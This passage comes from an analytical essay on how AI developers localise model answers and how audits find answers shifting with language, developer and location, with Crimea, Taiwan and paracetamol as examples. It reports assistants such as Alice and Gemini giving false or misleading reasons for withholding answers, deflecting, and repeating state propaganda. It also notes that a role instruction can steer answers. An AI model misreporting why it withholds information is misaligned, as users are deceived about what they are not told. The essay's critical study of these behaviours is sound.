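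The order doesn't apply to the answers that ordinary users get from ChatGPT or Claude. It could still affect those answers, because a company that trains one model for all its customers has a reason to train it to meet the government's terms.

Neither principle specifies who decides what is true. This omission becomes obvious when an agency buys a model that contradicts it. The CDC, for example, no longer considers it evidence-based to say that vaccines do not cause autism. A model that tells CDC staff that large studies have found no link follows the truth-seeking principle as written, but the CDC would judge whether it had complied. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty doesn't resolve this, because the disagreement is partly about how much uncertainty remains.

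### OpenAI's promise about local versions

OpenAI adapts its models for particular countries through its OpenAI for Countries programme, and has been piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets limits on these changes. Localisation may change language or tone, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, each affected answer will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, "without disclosing the redacted content itself". OpenAI will also identify anything it adds.

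An Italian version could, for example, use the brand name Tachipirina for paracetamol, but couldn't describe the sibling studies as weaker or stronger than the English version does. If a country made it illegal to mention the UN vote on Crimea, ChatGPT could leave the vote out but would have to tell the user that it had omitted something to comply with the law.

The promise appears stricter than OpenAI's rules for model behaviour from October 2025. The *Model Spec* (2025) states that localisation should never override its more important principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". Read literally, this exception could allow a local law to override the rule on objectivity completely. The February post repeats the commitment without the exception and deals with legal requirements in a separate promise about disclosure. OpenAI may have meant to narrow the exception to omissions and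 additions that users can see, or only to explain how it would use the exception. The first reading protects users much better, because a law could then remove facts from an answer but not change them.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI also promises that its own products, such as ChatGPT, will never use system messages, the company's hidden instructions to the model, to "intentionally compromise objectivity". This rules out one way of slanting a local version. The promise doesn't mention separate filters, and a company that removes a fact under a court order could say it intended only to obey the court.

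OpenAI revised the rules again on 29 October 2026, reorganising them around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". This finding is some evidence that the company still allows for legal compliance, and nothing in it suggests that OpenAI has abandoned the February promise.

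OpenAI promises disclosure only for products it offers directly to consumers, which is narrower than the title of the February post suggests. The 2025 rules encourage, but don't require, businesses that build on its models and organisations that manage ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles. A ministry could therefore build a chatbot on an OpenAI model and not disclose what it omits. Even the Estonian pilot may fall outside the promise, since it uses ChatGPT Edu, a product for schools and universities. OpenAI says users can always get a transparent version through its consumer products, but those products are unavailable in some countries.

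### When disclosure is not enough

If a user asks Alice, the Russian company Yandex's assistant, about *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel about a gay relationship at a Soviet summer camp, Alice will probably reply that it doesn't know enough to answer. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* reports that Alice has the information and may begin to reveal it under indirect questioning before a filter stops it. The user therefore gets no answer and a false reason for it. If Alice disclosed that Russian law restricts the subject, the user would at least know to look elsewhere.

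A notice is more useful when it is more specific. A user who reads "This answer omits information about the legal status of Crimea" knows roughly what to search for, while one who reads "This answer omits some information because of local law" does not. But a very precise notice, such as "we can't tell you that most states reject the annexation", reveals the redacted content, which OpenAI has promised not to do. The company has to choose a wording somewhere between these, and its February post gives no example.

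An answer that gives Russia's argument for the annexation and omits Ukraine's changes the balance of facts, so it breaks the promise about balance even if it includes a good notice about the omission. If the law forbids Ukraine's argument, the model could leave out Russia's as well, say who governs the peninsula, and explain that it can't discuss the legal dispute fully.

Telling users that information has been left out is sometimes not enough to keep them safe. Suppose a government prohibited anyone from telling pregnant women that paracetamol is a suitable treatment for fever. A pregnant woman with a high fever would need that advice immediately, and a notice that it is missing wouldn't tell her what to take. OpenAI separately promises "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information", and the 2025 rules include no legal exception to that promise. If OpenAI means what it promises,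 it would have to defy such a law or withdraw the product.

A law that demands a false statement poses a different problem, because a developer can't comply by leaving something out. OpenAI's promise to identify added information helps if the law lets the company attribute the statement. "The government requires us to include this statement: Crimea has always been Russian" is an honest sentence, even though the claim inside it is false. Singapore's corrections work similarly. If the government requires the model to make the claim without attribution, no disclosure can make the answer honest. The developer could go to court, have the model refuse to discuss the subject, or leave the country. Refusal may not be possible everywhere, since China's standard limits how many ordinary questions a model can refuse.

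Laws can also forbid a developer from disclosing that it has left something out. India's rules on blocking online content require "strict confidentiality" about requests and the action taken on them. When X withheld thousands of accounts in India in May 2025, it said it could not publish the government's orders, but users could still see that an account was missing. A developer in the same position could use a general notice that doesn't mention the order. If that were also illegal, it could publish a standing warning outside the country that its answers there may be incomplete. People who travel or read foreign news might see the warning, but most of the affected users wouldn't. In that case, OpenAI couldn't keep its promise to disclose omissions in each answer.

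### What other developers promise

Anthropic, Google and xAI do not appear to have made an equivalent promise about local laws. The closest is in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document on how the model should behave, published in January 2026. Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, but it needn't say why. This applies whether it refuses for legal or other reasons, including in products that other companies build on Claude, whatever those companies' instructions. OpenAI's promise requires more explanation but covers fewer products. Anthropic also keeps Claude out of some countries, including China and Russia, which avoids some of these conflicts but leaves users there with other models.

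Google reports government requests to remove content from its services, but a Gemini user can't tell from a total published months later that something is missing from an answer. In 2024, Google stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections around the world. Users who asked one saw the message "I'm still learning how to answer this question". This was about as uninformative as Alice's explanation, because it left out that Google had deliberately restricted these answers.

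xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, in May 2025. It did so after what it called an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Anyone can now look for an instruction about a particular country, provided that xAI publishes every version promptly. The prompts don't reveal what the model learned in training or what a filter removes afterwards. They also give no warning in the conversation itself, so a user in Turkey would have to know where to look.

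Chinese developers disclose the least in the answer itself. DeepSeek's app often meets a sensitive question with a stock reply that the subject is beyond its current scope, and sometimes deletes an answer it has begun to show, without mentioning the law in either case. But DeepSeek also releases its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so companies abroad can run the same model without the app's filter and compare the two sets of answers. Users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can't make that comparison. Any restrictions DeepSeek built in during training remain in the downloaded model unless someone retrains it.

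## How models answer now in different languages and countries

A model's answer can change with the language of the question, the company that developed the model, or the country the user is in. Researchers have tested language the most, and it affects answers about wars, borders and national heroes, usually by changing the emphasis rather than making the answer false. The developer matters most for questions about Chinese and Russian politics. Hardly anyone has tested whether people in different countries who ask the same political or medical question in the same language get the same answer.

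### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) is the widest test of language. Chupilkin asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how much they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, ten with a pro-Russian framing and ten with a pro-Ukrainian one. Each model scored each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 scores.

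For each language, Chupilkin took the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements and subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. The balance can range from −100 (complete agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements and none with the pro-Russian ones) to +100 (the reverse). It was negative in all 112 languages, so the models agreed more with the pro-Ukrainian statements even in Russian (−45.0), though by much less than in Ukrainian (−70.5). The balance was −53.9 in Swedish, −42.7 in Mandarin and −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

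Ukrainian, rather than Russian, is the unusual language here. When Chupilkin converted the results into country scores using official languages, the average country had a balance of −47.9, only 3 points from the Russian score. Someone who asks in Russian therefore gets roughly the average treatment, but asking in Ukrainian brings markedly stronger support for Ukraine.

The country scores also correlate with real political divisions. The balance had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of the public that views Russia favourably (across 35 countries), 0.38 with a failure to support Ukraine in UN votes (183 countries), and −0.71 with aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the donor's economy (41 countries). It statistically accounts for about half of the variation in aid but only 15% of the variation in UN votes.

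Some of the spread may come from models handling some languages poorly. A model that is weak in Sango would probably give middling scores to both sides, which would move the balance towards zero and look like a lean towards Russia. Chupilkin relied on automatic checks of the translations, which can't rule this out. The result for aid is less likely to be affected, because most donors are wealthy countries whose languages have plenty of text online.

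The statements are framings rather than checkable facts. One pair, for example, is about whether Russia's historical ties give it a legitimate basis for claiming Crimea, and whether Ukraine's recognised borders give Ukraine one. A model could reasonably agree with both. None of the 20 statements covers who governs Crimea or how the UN voted, and the models might well answer those questions the same way in every language. The study therefore measures how favourable a model's answers are to each side's case, which could affect the tone of an answer about Crimea without introducing errors.

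### Who invented the radio

An audit of disputed inventions comes closer to matters of record. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models about 21 inventions and discoveries for which different people, mostly from different countries, have a documented claim. They asked in 12 languages and used another model to identify the claimants named in each of 75,896 answers. Less famous claimants appeared more often when the question was in the language of the country that celebrates them:

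| Claimant | Invention | Answers naming the claimant, home language | Answers naming the claimant, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | 85% (Russian) | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | 98% (Chinese) | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | 81% (Portuguese) | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | 89% (Italian) | 83% |
| The Wright brothers | Aeroplane | 99% (English) | 98% |

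Guey and colleagues found that asking in a claimant's home language raised the odds that the answer named that claimant by about 80%, after controlling for answer length, fame and the form of the question. Answers in the home language were slightly shorter than the others, so the extra names don't come from longer answers.

The audit also found that 4.6% of answers left out rival claimants altogether and presented one person as the undisputed inventor. That figure is low partly because about four in five of the questions named two claimants ("Who invented the telephone, Bell or Meucci?"), which indicates that there is a dispute. When the question named no claimants ("Who invented the telephone?"), as most people would ask it, 11.2% of answers left out the rivals. The rate also varied widely by subject. For insulin, 23.6% of answers credited one person alone, usually leaving out the Romanian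 scientist Nicolae Paulescu.

This measure misses some omissions. Only 0.8% of answers about the radio named a single inventor, yet about half of the answers in languages other than Russian left out Popov. An answer that names Guglielmo Marconi and Nikola Tesla shows that the invention is disputed but omits the Russian side. An answer about Crimea could likewise give the American and Ukrainian positions but omit the Russian one.

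The coding was automatic. A second model almost always agreed about which names appeared, but no person checked a sample. Nine of the 12 languages are European, and only one of the disputes has a main claimant from China. Guey and colleagues also point out that a Russian user may be glad to hear about Popov, but they object that an English-speaking user can't tell from the answer that the Russian version is likely to include another name.

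### From state media to a model's answers

One explanation for these differences is that governments influence what people write in their countries' languages, and models learn from that text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in six linked studies, five of them on China, published in *Nature* as *State media control influences large language models*.

Researchers first looked for state-directed news in CulturaX, a public collection of training text with nearly 190 million Chinese documents. They compared these documents with articles that newspapers had printed from government scripts and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. About 3.1 million documents in the collection, or 1.64%, shared long passages with this material. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only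 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the official wording had spread to other parts of the web. These figures describe only one public collection, and the companies behind the main commercial models don't publish their training text.

To get around this, Waight and colleagues tested whether GPT and Claude models had memorised official phrases. They took 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-directed news and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases almost word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The most likely reason is that the official phrases were in the training text. But memorising the phrases doesn't mean that they changed the models' other answers.

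The third study, an experiment, is the only direct test of whether state media changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, a fairly small model from Meta with very little Chinese in its training text, and trained it further on one of three kinds of Chinese document: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other documents shifted answers the same way, but less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

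This shows that scripted news can cause more favourable answers. The effect may differ in size in a commercial model, because that model learns from far more text and because the scripted articles here came last in training, when text probably has the most influence.

In the fourth study, researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that judges couldn't tell which language each question had been asked in. Nine research assistants picked GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. When a model judged the answers, it picked the one to the Chinese-language question 84.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, both higher than for smaller models from the same companies.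 The fifth study found the same pattern with questions real people had asked online.

Only the language changed in these two studies, so language caused the difference. But the studies don't show that state media was the reason, because people who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China, on average, than people who write in English, even without direction from the state.

The last study is a correlational comparison of 37 countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, which makes it easier to link text in that language to one government. In countries with less press freedom, GPT and Claude models tended to describe the country's government and institutions more favourably in the local language than in English. In the freest countries there was little difference, or a slight one in the opposite direction. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced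 English as the comparison language. However, countries with little press freedom differ from free ones in many other ways, any of which could affect what people write.

Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence best explains them all. Their argument is reasonable for the direction of the effect, but its size in commercial models remains unknown. State influence also doesn't easily explain Chupilkin's results for Russian. If Russia's tightly controlled media dominated the training text, those results should have been well away from the average, but they were not. Russia is not among the 37 countries, probably because so many Russian speakers live elsewhere, and their writing may dilute state media's share of the text.

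Public health agencies, like state media, may influence models. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs of this influence, especially where a language is spoken mainly in one country. If so, a question asked in Italian about paracetamol could get an answer closer to the Italian regulator's wording even without a web search. None of the audits described here has tested that.

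### Taiwan and the problem of scoring

The result of an audit of answers about a disputed status can depend on the rule for what counts as a good answer. In February 2026, Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in English and in Chinese written with the traditional characters used in Taiwan. An answer passed only if it acknowledged the sovereignty and self-government of Taiwan, officially the Republic of China. It failed if it contained certain phrases associated with Beijing, such as "One China principle".

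Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and this scoring adopts Taiwan's position on the point in dispute, so it measures agreement with that position rather than accuracy. An answer that accurately described Beijing's claim could fail for using Beijing's terms. Several Western models scored lower in Chinese than in English, and Ko reports that their failed answers in Chinese more often included phrases like "From the perspective of the People's Republic of China". Someone who wanted to hear both positions might have preferred those answers.

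The developer made a larger difference than the language. GPT-5.2 passed all ten questions in both languages, while DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max passed none in either. But Chinese models didn't always do worse than Western ones. Mistral Large 3, from France, passed four questions in Chinese and three in English, fewer than China's MiniMax M2.

The evidence that language matters is weak here. Ko writes that 15 of the 17 models showed a language bias, but the listed scores differ between languages for only 12, usually by one or two questions out of ten. The largest gap was for DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko calls this gap statistically significant, with a 4.6% probability that chance alone would produce such a gap. But that calculation uses an approximation that is unreliable when only four answers changed. An exact calculation gives 12.5%,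 which is not significant by the usual standard.

Ko suggests that DeepSeek's developers may have deliberately trained it to spread propaganda in English, but acknowledges that this is speculative. A simpler possibility is that the model adapts its answer because traditional characters suggest a user in Taiwan. Repeating the questions in the simplified characters used in mainland China would help distinguish between these explanations, but Ko did not do so.

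### Separating the developer from the language

Research on territorial disputes goes back at least to BorderLines, a 2024 dataset by Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, who found that models' answers about who owns a territory were inconsistent across languages. Later researchers have tried to separate the effect of the question's language from that of the model's origin.

*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) compared how a Korean, a Chinese, a Japanese and an American model, along with GPT-4, answered questions about four disputes among Korea, China and Japan, using four languages and four question formats. The Korean model supported its home country most consistently. Of its 16 answers about the Dokdo islets, which Japan claims as Takeshima, 12 supported Korea and one supported Japan. The Chinese model was much less consistent. On the islands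 that China calls Diaoyu and Japan calls Senkaku, it supported China seven times and Japan six times, and it never supported China when the question was in English.

On simple national facts, by contrast, the language of the question mattered more than the model's origin. Kim and Kim asked questions such as "What is your country's name?", and a Korean question tended to get a Korean answer. But a model has no country, so such questions partly measure its guess about the user's country. The test of disputes is also very small, with 64 questions per model, and the models are old.

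The question's format also affected the answers. Models often gave neutral or unusable replies to open questions, but usually made a choice when the question demanded one. Some other audits, including Chupilkin's, make the model pick a side or give a score, so a person who asks an open question about Crimea may see much less partisanship than those audits' numbers suggest.

A developer's nationality doesn't reliably predict which side its model takes. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 109 historical events. For each event, the models were given two national views and asked which was correct. They could also answer that both were right or both were wrong. GigaChat-Max, from Russia's Sberbank, chose the American view over the Soviet view 64% of the time and over the Chinese view 71% of the time. In most of the comparisons between countries,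 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick called the two views equally correct more than half the time.

Instructions affected the models' answers far more than their country of origin did. Asking the models to be unbiased changed little, but telling them to answer as a Chinese patriot made all four choose the Chinese view over the American one at least 93% of the time. An operator could presumably do the same with a hidden instruction, whatever country the model comes from.

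But a model's developer does seem to make a large difference on questions about Chinese politics. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their questions, in both English and Chinese.

### Refusals and official wording

Chinese models also refuse some questions about China, partly because of the laws their developers work under. Researchers struggle to distinguish political censorship from general caution. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did so in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* by writing 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and setting each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. Only the names of the cities and the government changed. Models developed in China were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They were also more likely to refuse help with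 organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government.

The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that Chinese models are especially reluctant about politics. Liu and colleagues compared how often four Chinese and four American models refused harmful requests. The gap in refusal rates between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for others. But randomly assigning the eight models to the two groups would produce a result that large about 24% of the time.

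Counting refusals can also miss deflections, such as steering away from the request, which a user may not notice. When Liu and colleagues put their requests to the Chinese models in Chinese, the models more often deflected instead of openly refusing.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 models would comply with requests for help, rather than how they answered factual questions. The requests involved 50 critical but well-founded claims about China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Ten of the models complied less often than they did for other political content, but by less than ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often, at 83% compared with 70% for harmless political claims. Some of the largest drops were in Chinese models, and at least one of these drops appears to come from a filter in the company's service.

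Such filters sometimes visibly return an error instead of an answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) documents that DeepSeek's interface for software developers can return the message "Content Exists Risk". Ko asked Qwen3 Max "Is Taiwan a country?" and got only an error code.

Two audits of Russian models seem to contradict each other. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat had very high refusal rates in Russian, and refused most often when asked about politicians born in Russia. A January 2026 Policy Genome study, described by Euronews (2026), found that Yandex's assistant Alice refused questions in English but answered them in Russian, mostly with the Kremlin's version of events.

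The Policy Genome study put seven questions about Russian propaganda to six chatbots. According to Res Publica, the chatbot Alice refused six of the seven (86%) in English. In Russian it refused none and repeated state propaganda in six of its answers. In *I tested Russia's AI*, Policy Genome's founder, Samokhodskyi, writes that Alice told Russian speakers that Ukraine had started the war and that the massacre of civilians in Bucha was staged.

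The two findings may both be right. One audit used questions about named politicians, which a Russian company may prefer not to answer. The other used questions about events for which the state has an official account. Yandex may also have changed its product between the tests. Either way, Russian speakers were most affected, by non-answers in one audit and by official wording in the other. Unlike most of the problems above, Alice's claim about Bucha is false under any choice of definition or emphasis.

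Western companies have also restricted answers by language. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, consistently refused questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when Google's search engine could find the information. Not every refusal is deliberate, though. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* counted some answers as refusals because the model responded only that it didn't know the politician.

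### Where the user is

Nearly all these audits varied the language or the model and left out the user's location. When researchers change the location, they often change the language with it. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), an audit of election information, gave each simulated user a matching location and language, such as Poland and Polish. This setup is realistic, but it can't show whether the location or the language changed the answer.

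In *Location, Location, Generation*, Chen and Koudas (2026) varied the user's location in AI search, and they knew of no earlier work that had done so. In October 2026 they put 300 questions in English to ChatGPT and Gemini models with web search. Some questions asked for something nearby ("best plumber near me"), some had answers that depend on the place, such as tax rates, and some had nothing to do with place ("best robot vacuum"). The application can declare the user's location to the model, or the company can infer it from the user's internet connection.

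The researchers measured how much the cited websites changed between locations, beyond the change they saw when repeating a question from the same location. A score of 0 means that location made no difference.

| Comparison | Nearby | Depends on place | Not local |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, declared location in another country | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT, connection in another country | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
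| Gemini, connection in another country | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

ChatGPT responded to the declared location, down to the city, and ignored the internet connection. Gemini responded only to the country of the internet connection, and it changed many of its sources even for questions that had nothing to do with place.

This could matter for a question about paracetamol, even though that isn't a local question either. A Gemini user in London may get different sources from one in New York, perhaps the MHRA instead of the FDA. Chen and Koudas found that when an application didn't declare a location, ChatGPT's sources were much closer to those for American cities than to those for cities abroad. A British pharmacy that built an assistant this way and forgot to declare its location might therefore get mostly American sources.

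All of this is inferred from questions about shopping and services, since Chen and Koudas didn't ask about politics or the safety of medicines. They recorded which websites and businesses the answers mentioned, but not whether the conclusions changed. They also used developer APIs, mostly with small models, and consumer apps may treat location differently.

The missing test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask the same model about Crimea in Russian from Moscow, Riga and Almaty, with web search turned on, and then repeat the questions in English. They would need to control the declared location and the internet connection, and use the consumer apps, because country-specific filters may exist only in those apps. For models that aren't officially available in Russia, they would have to limit the test to Riga and Almaty.

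## Deferring to an authority

A model defers when it answers with the verdict of an authority or fact-checker that its developer has chosen. The developer could choose the user's national authority, an international body, independent fact-checkers, the majority of authorities, or specialists in the field. If the model adopted one agency's verdict in both English and Italian, its answers in the two languages could become more alike.

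### Why a model might defer

The best general argument for deference is that the model makes mistakes. It can misread a study, repeat advice that an agency has since withdrawn, or give in to a persistent user with a clever argument, and it may then make the same mistake with very many people. A drug regulator makes mistakes too, but it has unpublished trial data, staff who have spent years reading such data, and a procedure for correcting its errors.

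Deference also makes sense in an emergency. Suppose a city tells residents to boil their tap water, and the model finds a fairly convincing argument that only one district has a problem. Boiling water is easy and an infection can be serious, so the model should repeat the city's instruction even if its own argument is probably right. Some instructions also work only when most people follow them. If half the drivers in an evacuation take a slightly better road against the traffic, the result may be worse than if everyone takes the official route.

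Neither argument helps a model choose between two authorities that disagree. Both are also stronger reasons to repeat an authority's instructions than to assert its claims as fact. For example, a model can tell people to boil their water without claiming that every district's supply is contaminated.

### The case for each rule

A national authority knows local conditions. WHO recommends the tuberculosis vaccine BCG soon after birth in countries where the disease is common, while doctors in the United States rarely give it because tuberculosis is rare there. Each policy is reasonable in its own country, so a model that gave every parent the same advice would be wrong in some countries. National authorities also know which products are on sale and which emergency number to call.

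National authorities also have democratic legitimacy in countries that hold free elections. Voters can remove a government whose health ministry performs badly, but people in Indonesia can't vote out the management of a Californian AI company. This is a good reason to let the ministry decide matters of policy. British law, for example, limits supermarkets to packs of 16 paracetamol tablets, and a model should tell British users so. But a vote can't change whether paracetamol causes autism, so legitimacy is a much better reason to defer on rules than on facts.

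A model that follows an international body can give the same answer on both sides of a border, and no single government controls that body. But international bodies can be wrong. On 28 March 2020 WHO posted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne", and it now says that the virus spreads through the air. A model that deferred to WHO that spring would have given the wrong answer in every country. A developer can't fix this by naming both a national and an international authority, as YouTube did, unless it also decides which takes priority.

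Independent fact-checkers judge claims rather than give advice, and accredited ones can contradict their own governments. But they check only a small share of what people ask about, and mostly in widely spoken languages.

Under the majority rule, one captured or careless agency can't change the answer on its own. The specialists rule has the model defer to whoever knows most about the question. This seems the most natural of the five rules for a scientific claim, but the developer has to decide which field the question belongs to, and people outside a field often find it hard to tell who its specialists are.

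### How far a verdict should move belief

A verdict of "false" is strong evidence only if the body that issued it says "false" much more often about false claims than about true ones. Suppose a fact-checker rates 90% of the false claims it examines as "false", but also mistakenly rates 20% of the true ones that way. The verdict is then 4.5 times as likely if a claim is false than if it is true, a figure called the likelihood ratio. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1 by 4.5 gives odds of 4.5 to 1 that it is false, or a probability of about 82%.

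A second "false" verdict from an independent fact-checker with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 4.5 again. If the second fact-checker copied the first, it would have said "false" whether or not the claim was false, so its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

| After the first "false" verdict | Ratio | Odds that the claim is false | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
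| Nothing more | – | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| A second, independent "false" | 4.5 | 20.25 to 1 | 95% |
| A "false" from a checker that copies the first half the time | 1.58 | 7.1 to 1 | 88% |
| A "false" from a checker that always copies the first | 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| A "false" from a body that would say so either way | 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| A second, independent checker clears the claim | 0.125 | 0.56 to 1 | 36% |

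In the last row, one vote each way favors the claim being true. This kind of checker clears 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so a clearance is eight times as likely for a true claim. A rejection is only 4.5 times as likely for a false claim, so the clearance is stronger evidence.

How likely a claim was before the verdict also matters. If good studies had already made it 90% likely to be true, one "false" verdict would raise the chance that it is false from 10% to only 33%. A model that simply adopts the verdict ignores those studies.

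Nobody has measured these percentages for most real agencies, because that would require an independent way to tell which claims were true. But one can often spot a body with a ratio near 1. Russian law punishes public calls to return Crimea, so a Russian official will call the peninsula Russian whatever the merits of the legal case, and a Ukrainian official would just as reliably call it Ukrainian. Neither statement should change a model's view of who is right under international law.

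The same test applies to the American announcement about paracetamol. Techdirt's *Trump Admin Tells Expecting Mothers To Avoid Tylenol* (2025) reports that Kennedy, the health secretary, promised in April to know the cause of autism by September. An official who sets such a deadline is likely to announce a cause whether or not research has found one, so the September announcement was weak evidence. His October admission that the evidence was not "sufficient" deserves more weight, because he would have had little reason to make it if he had strong evidence.

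### Counting heads

The classic argument for the majority rule is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. If voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each authority is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time.

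The theorem also implies that when voters are worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. If each authority is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven 25%. Health agencies are presumably better than chance on most medical questions. Independence is the harder condition to meet, because the EMA, the MHRA and WHO read largely the same studies of paracetamol. If one of them misreads a study, the others will probably catch it, but all three may make the same mistake if the Swedish records used in the largest study are wrong.

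In *Experts*, an article on how a layperson should choose between rival experts, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) warns against simply counting how many experts hold each view. If a guru's followers accept whatever the guru tells them, a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word. The same applies to the copying checker in the example above.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle is not always true. One possible exception is a copier who chooses its source well. Suppose a small country's regulator compares several foreign agencies over many years, decides that the EMA is the most reliable, and adopts its advice from then on. The regulator has not studied paracetamol, so it provides no new evidence about the drug. But its choice is some evidence that the EMA is reliable, so a model that knew little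 about the EMA should become slightly more confident in the EMA's verdict.

### Choosing between experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to compare two experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified outsiders think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. A model can look for all five, for example by checking whether critics of the Swedish study of siblings have answered its authors' replies, or how an agency's past warnings turned out.

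It is difficult to use experts' interests to judge whom to trust when all of them have some. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what people should do if all the experts may be biased, or if nobody can tell which ones are. The Tylenol (paracetamol) lawsuits are an example, since the families and the manufacturer both call experts who support their side. Discounting every expert with an interest could leave hardly anyone to ask. It is more useful to look for statements that go against an expert's interest and to check whether bodies with opposite interests agree. The FDA had reasons to support the president in September 2025 and the European regulators did not, yet neither said that paracetamol had been shown to cause autism.

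*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad ways to choose between experts: judging the issue yourself, or judging the people. It considers the first "extremely unpromising" for a novice, because the experts know far more. But a model can know much more of the research than an ordinary novice does. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* notes that Goldman used the term "weak expertise" for knowledge of the literature in a field. A model that has read hundreds of papers on paracetamol has a good deal of weak expertise, although it has never treated a patient or run a study. It can often see that an agency's statement doesn't match the research the agency cites.

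### When equals disagree

Philosophers also argue about what to do when two equally competent people have the same evidence and reach different conclusions. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually reliable, but one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident, because neither has a reason independent of the disagreement to think the other made the mistake. Thomas Kelly replies that the evidence still counts, so a friend who did the sum correctly has better grounds than the other and needn't treat the two answers as equally likely.

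Christensen's view implies that when two equally reliable agencies disagree, a model should be unsure which is right. Kelly's view is that it should also consider which agency handled the evidence better. Developers who worry about their model's errors will tend to prefer Christensen's view, while those who trust it to read studies will prefer Kelly's.

The dispute matters more for vaccines than for paracetamol. Regulators mostly agree that nobody has shown that paracetamol causes autism, so a model has no conflicting estimates to average. On whether vaccines cause autism, WHO and the CDC now contradict each other. A few years ago most people would have considered the two agencies equals. If they are still equals, Christensen's argument suggests that a model should have become much less sure that vaccines don't cause autism when the CDC changed its page in November 2025.

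Christensen argues that people shouldn't trust an equal less merely for disagreeing with them, since anyone could use that excuse to ignore every critic. The reasons for trusting them less have to come from outside the dispute. Here, the deal with a senator over the page's heading suggests that politics had influenced the wording, and by the following August Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link. A model could therefore give the new page little weight without first assuming that vaccines are safe.

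Averaging makes no sense when one country calls Crimea Russian and another calls it Ukrainian, because the two governments are making opposing legal claims rather than estimating an unknown number. A model can still be uncertain about how a court would rule.

### The sources models already favour

Models favour some sources over others even without a rule for choosing between them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* on 13 models with freely downloadable weights. They used invented people, places and organisations so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. They gave each model two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and asked it to choose between the two values.

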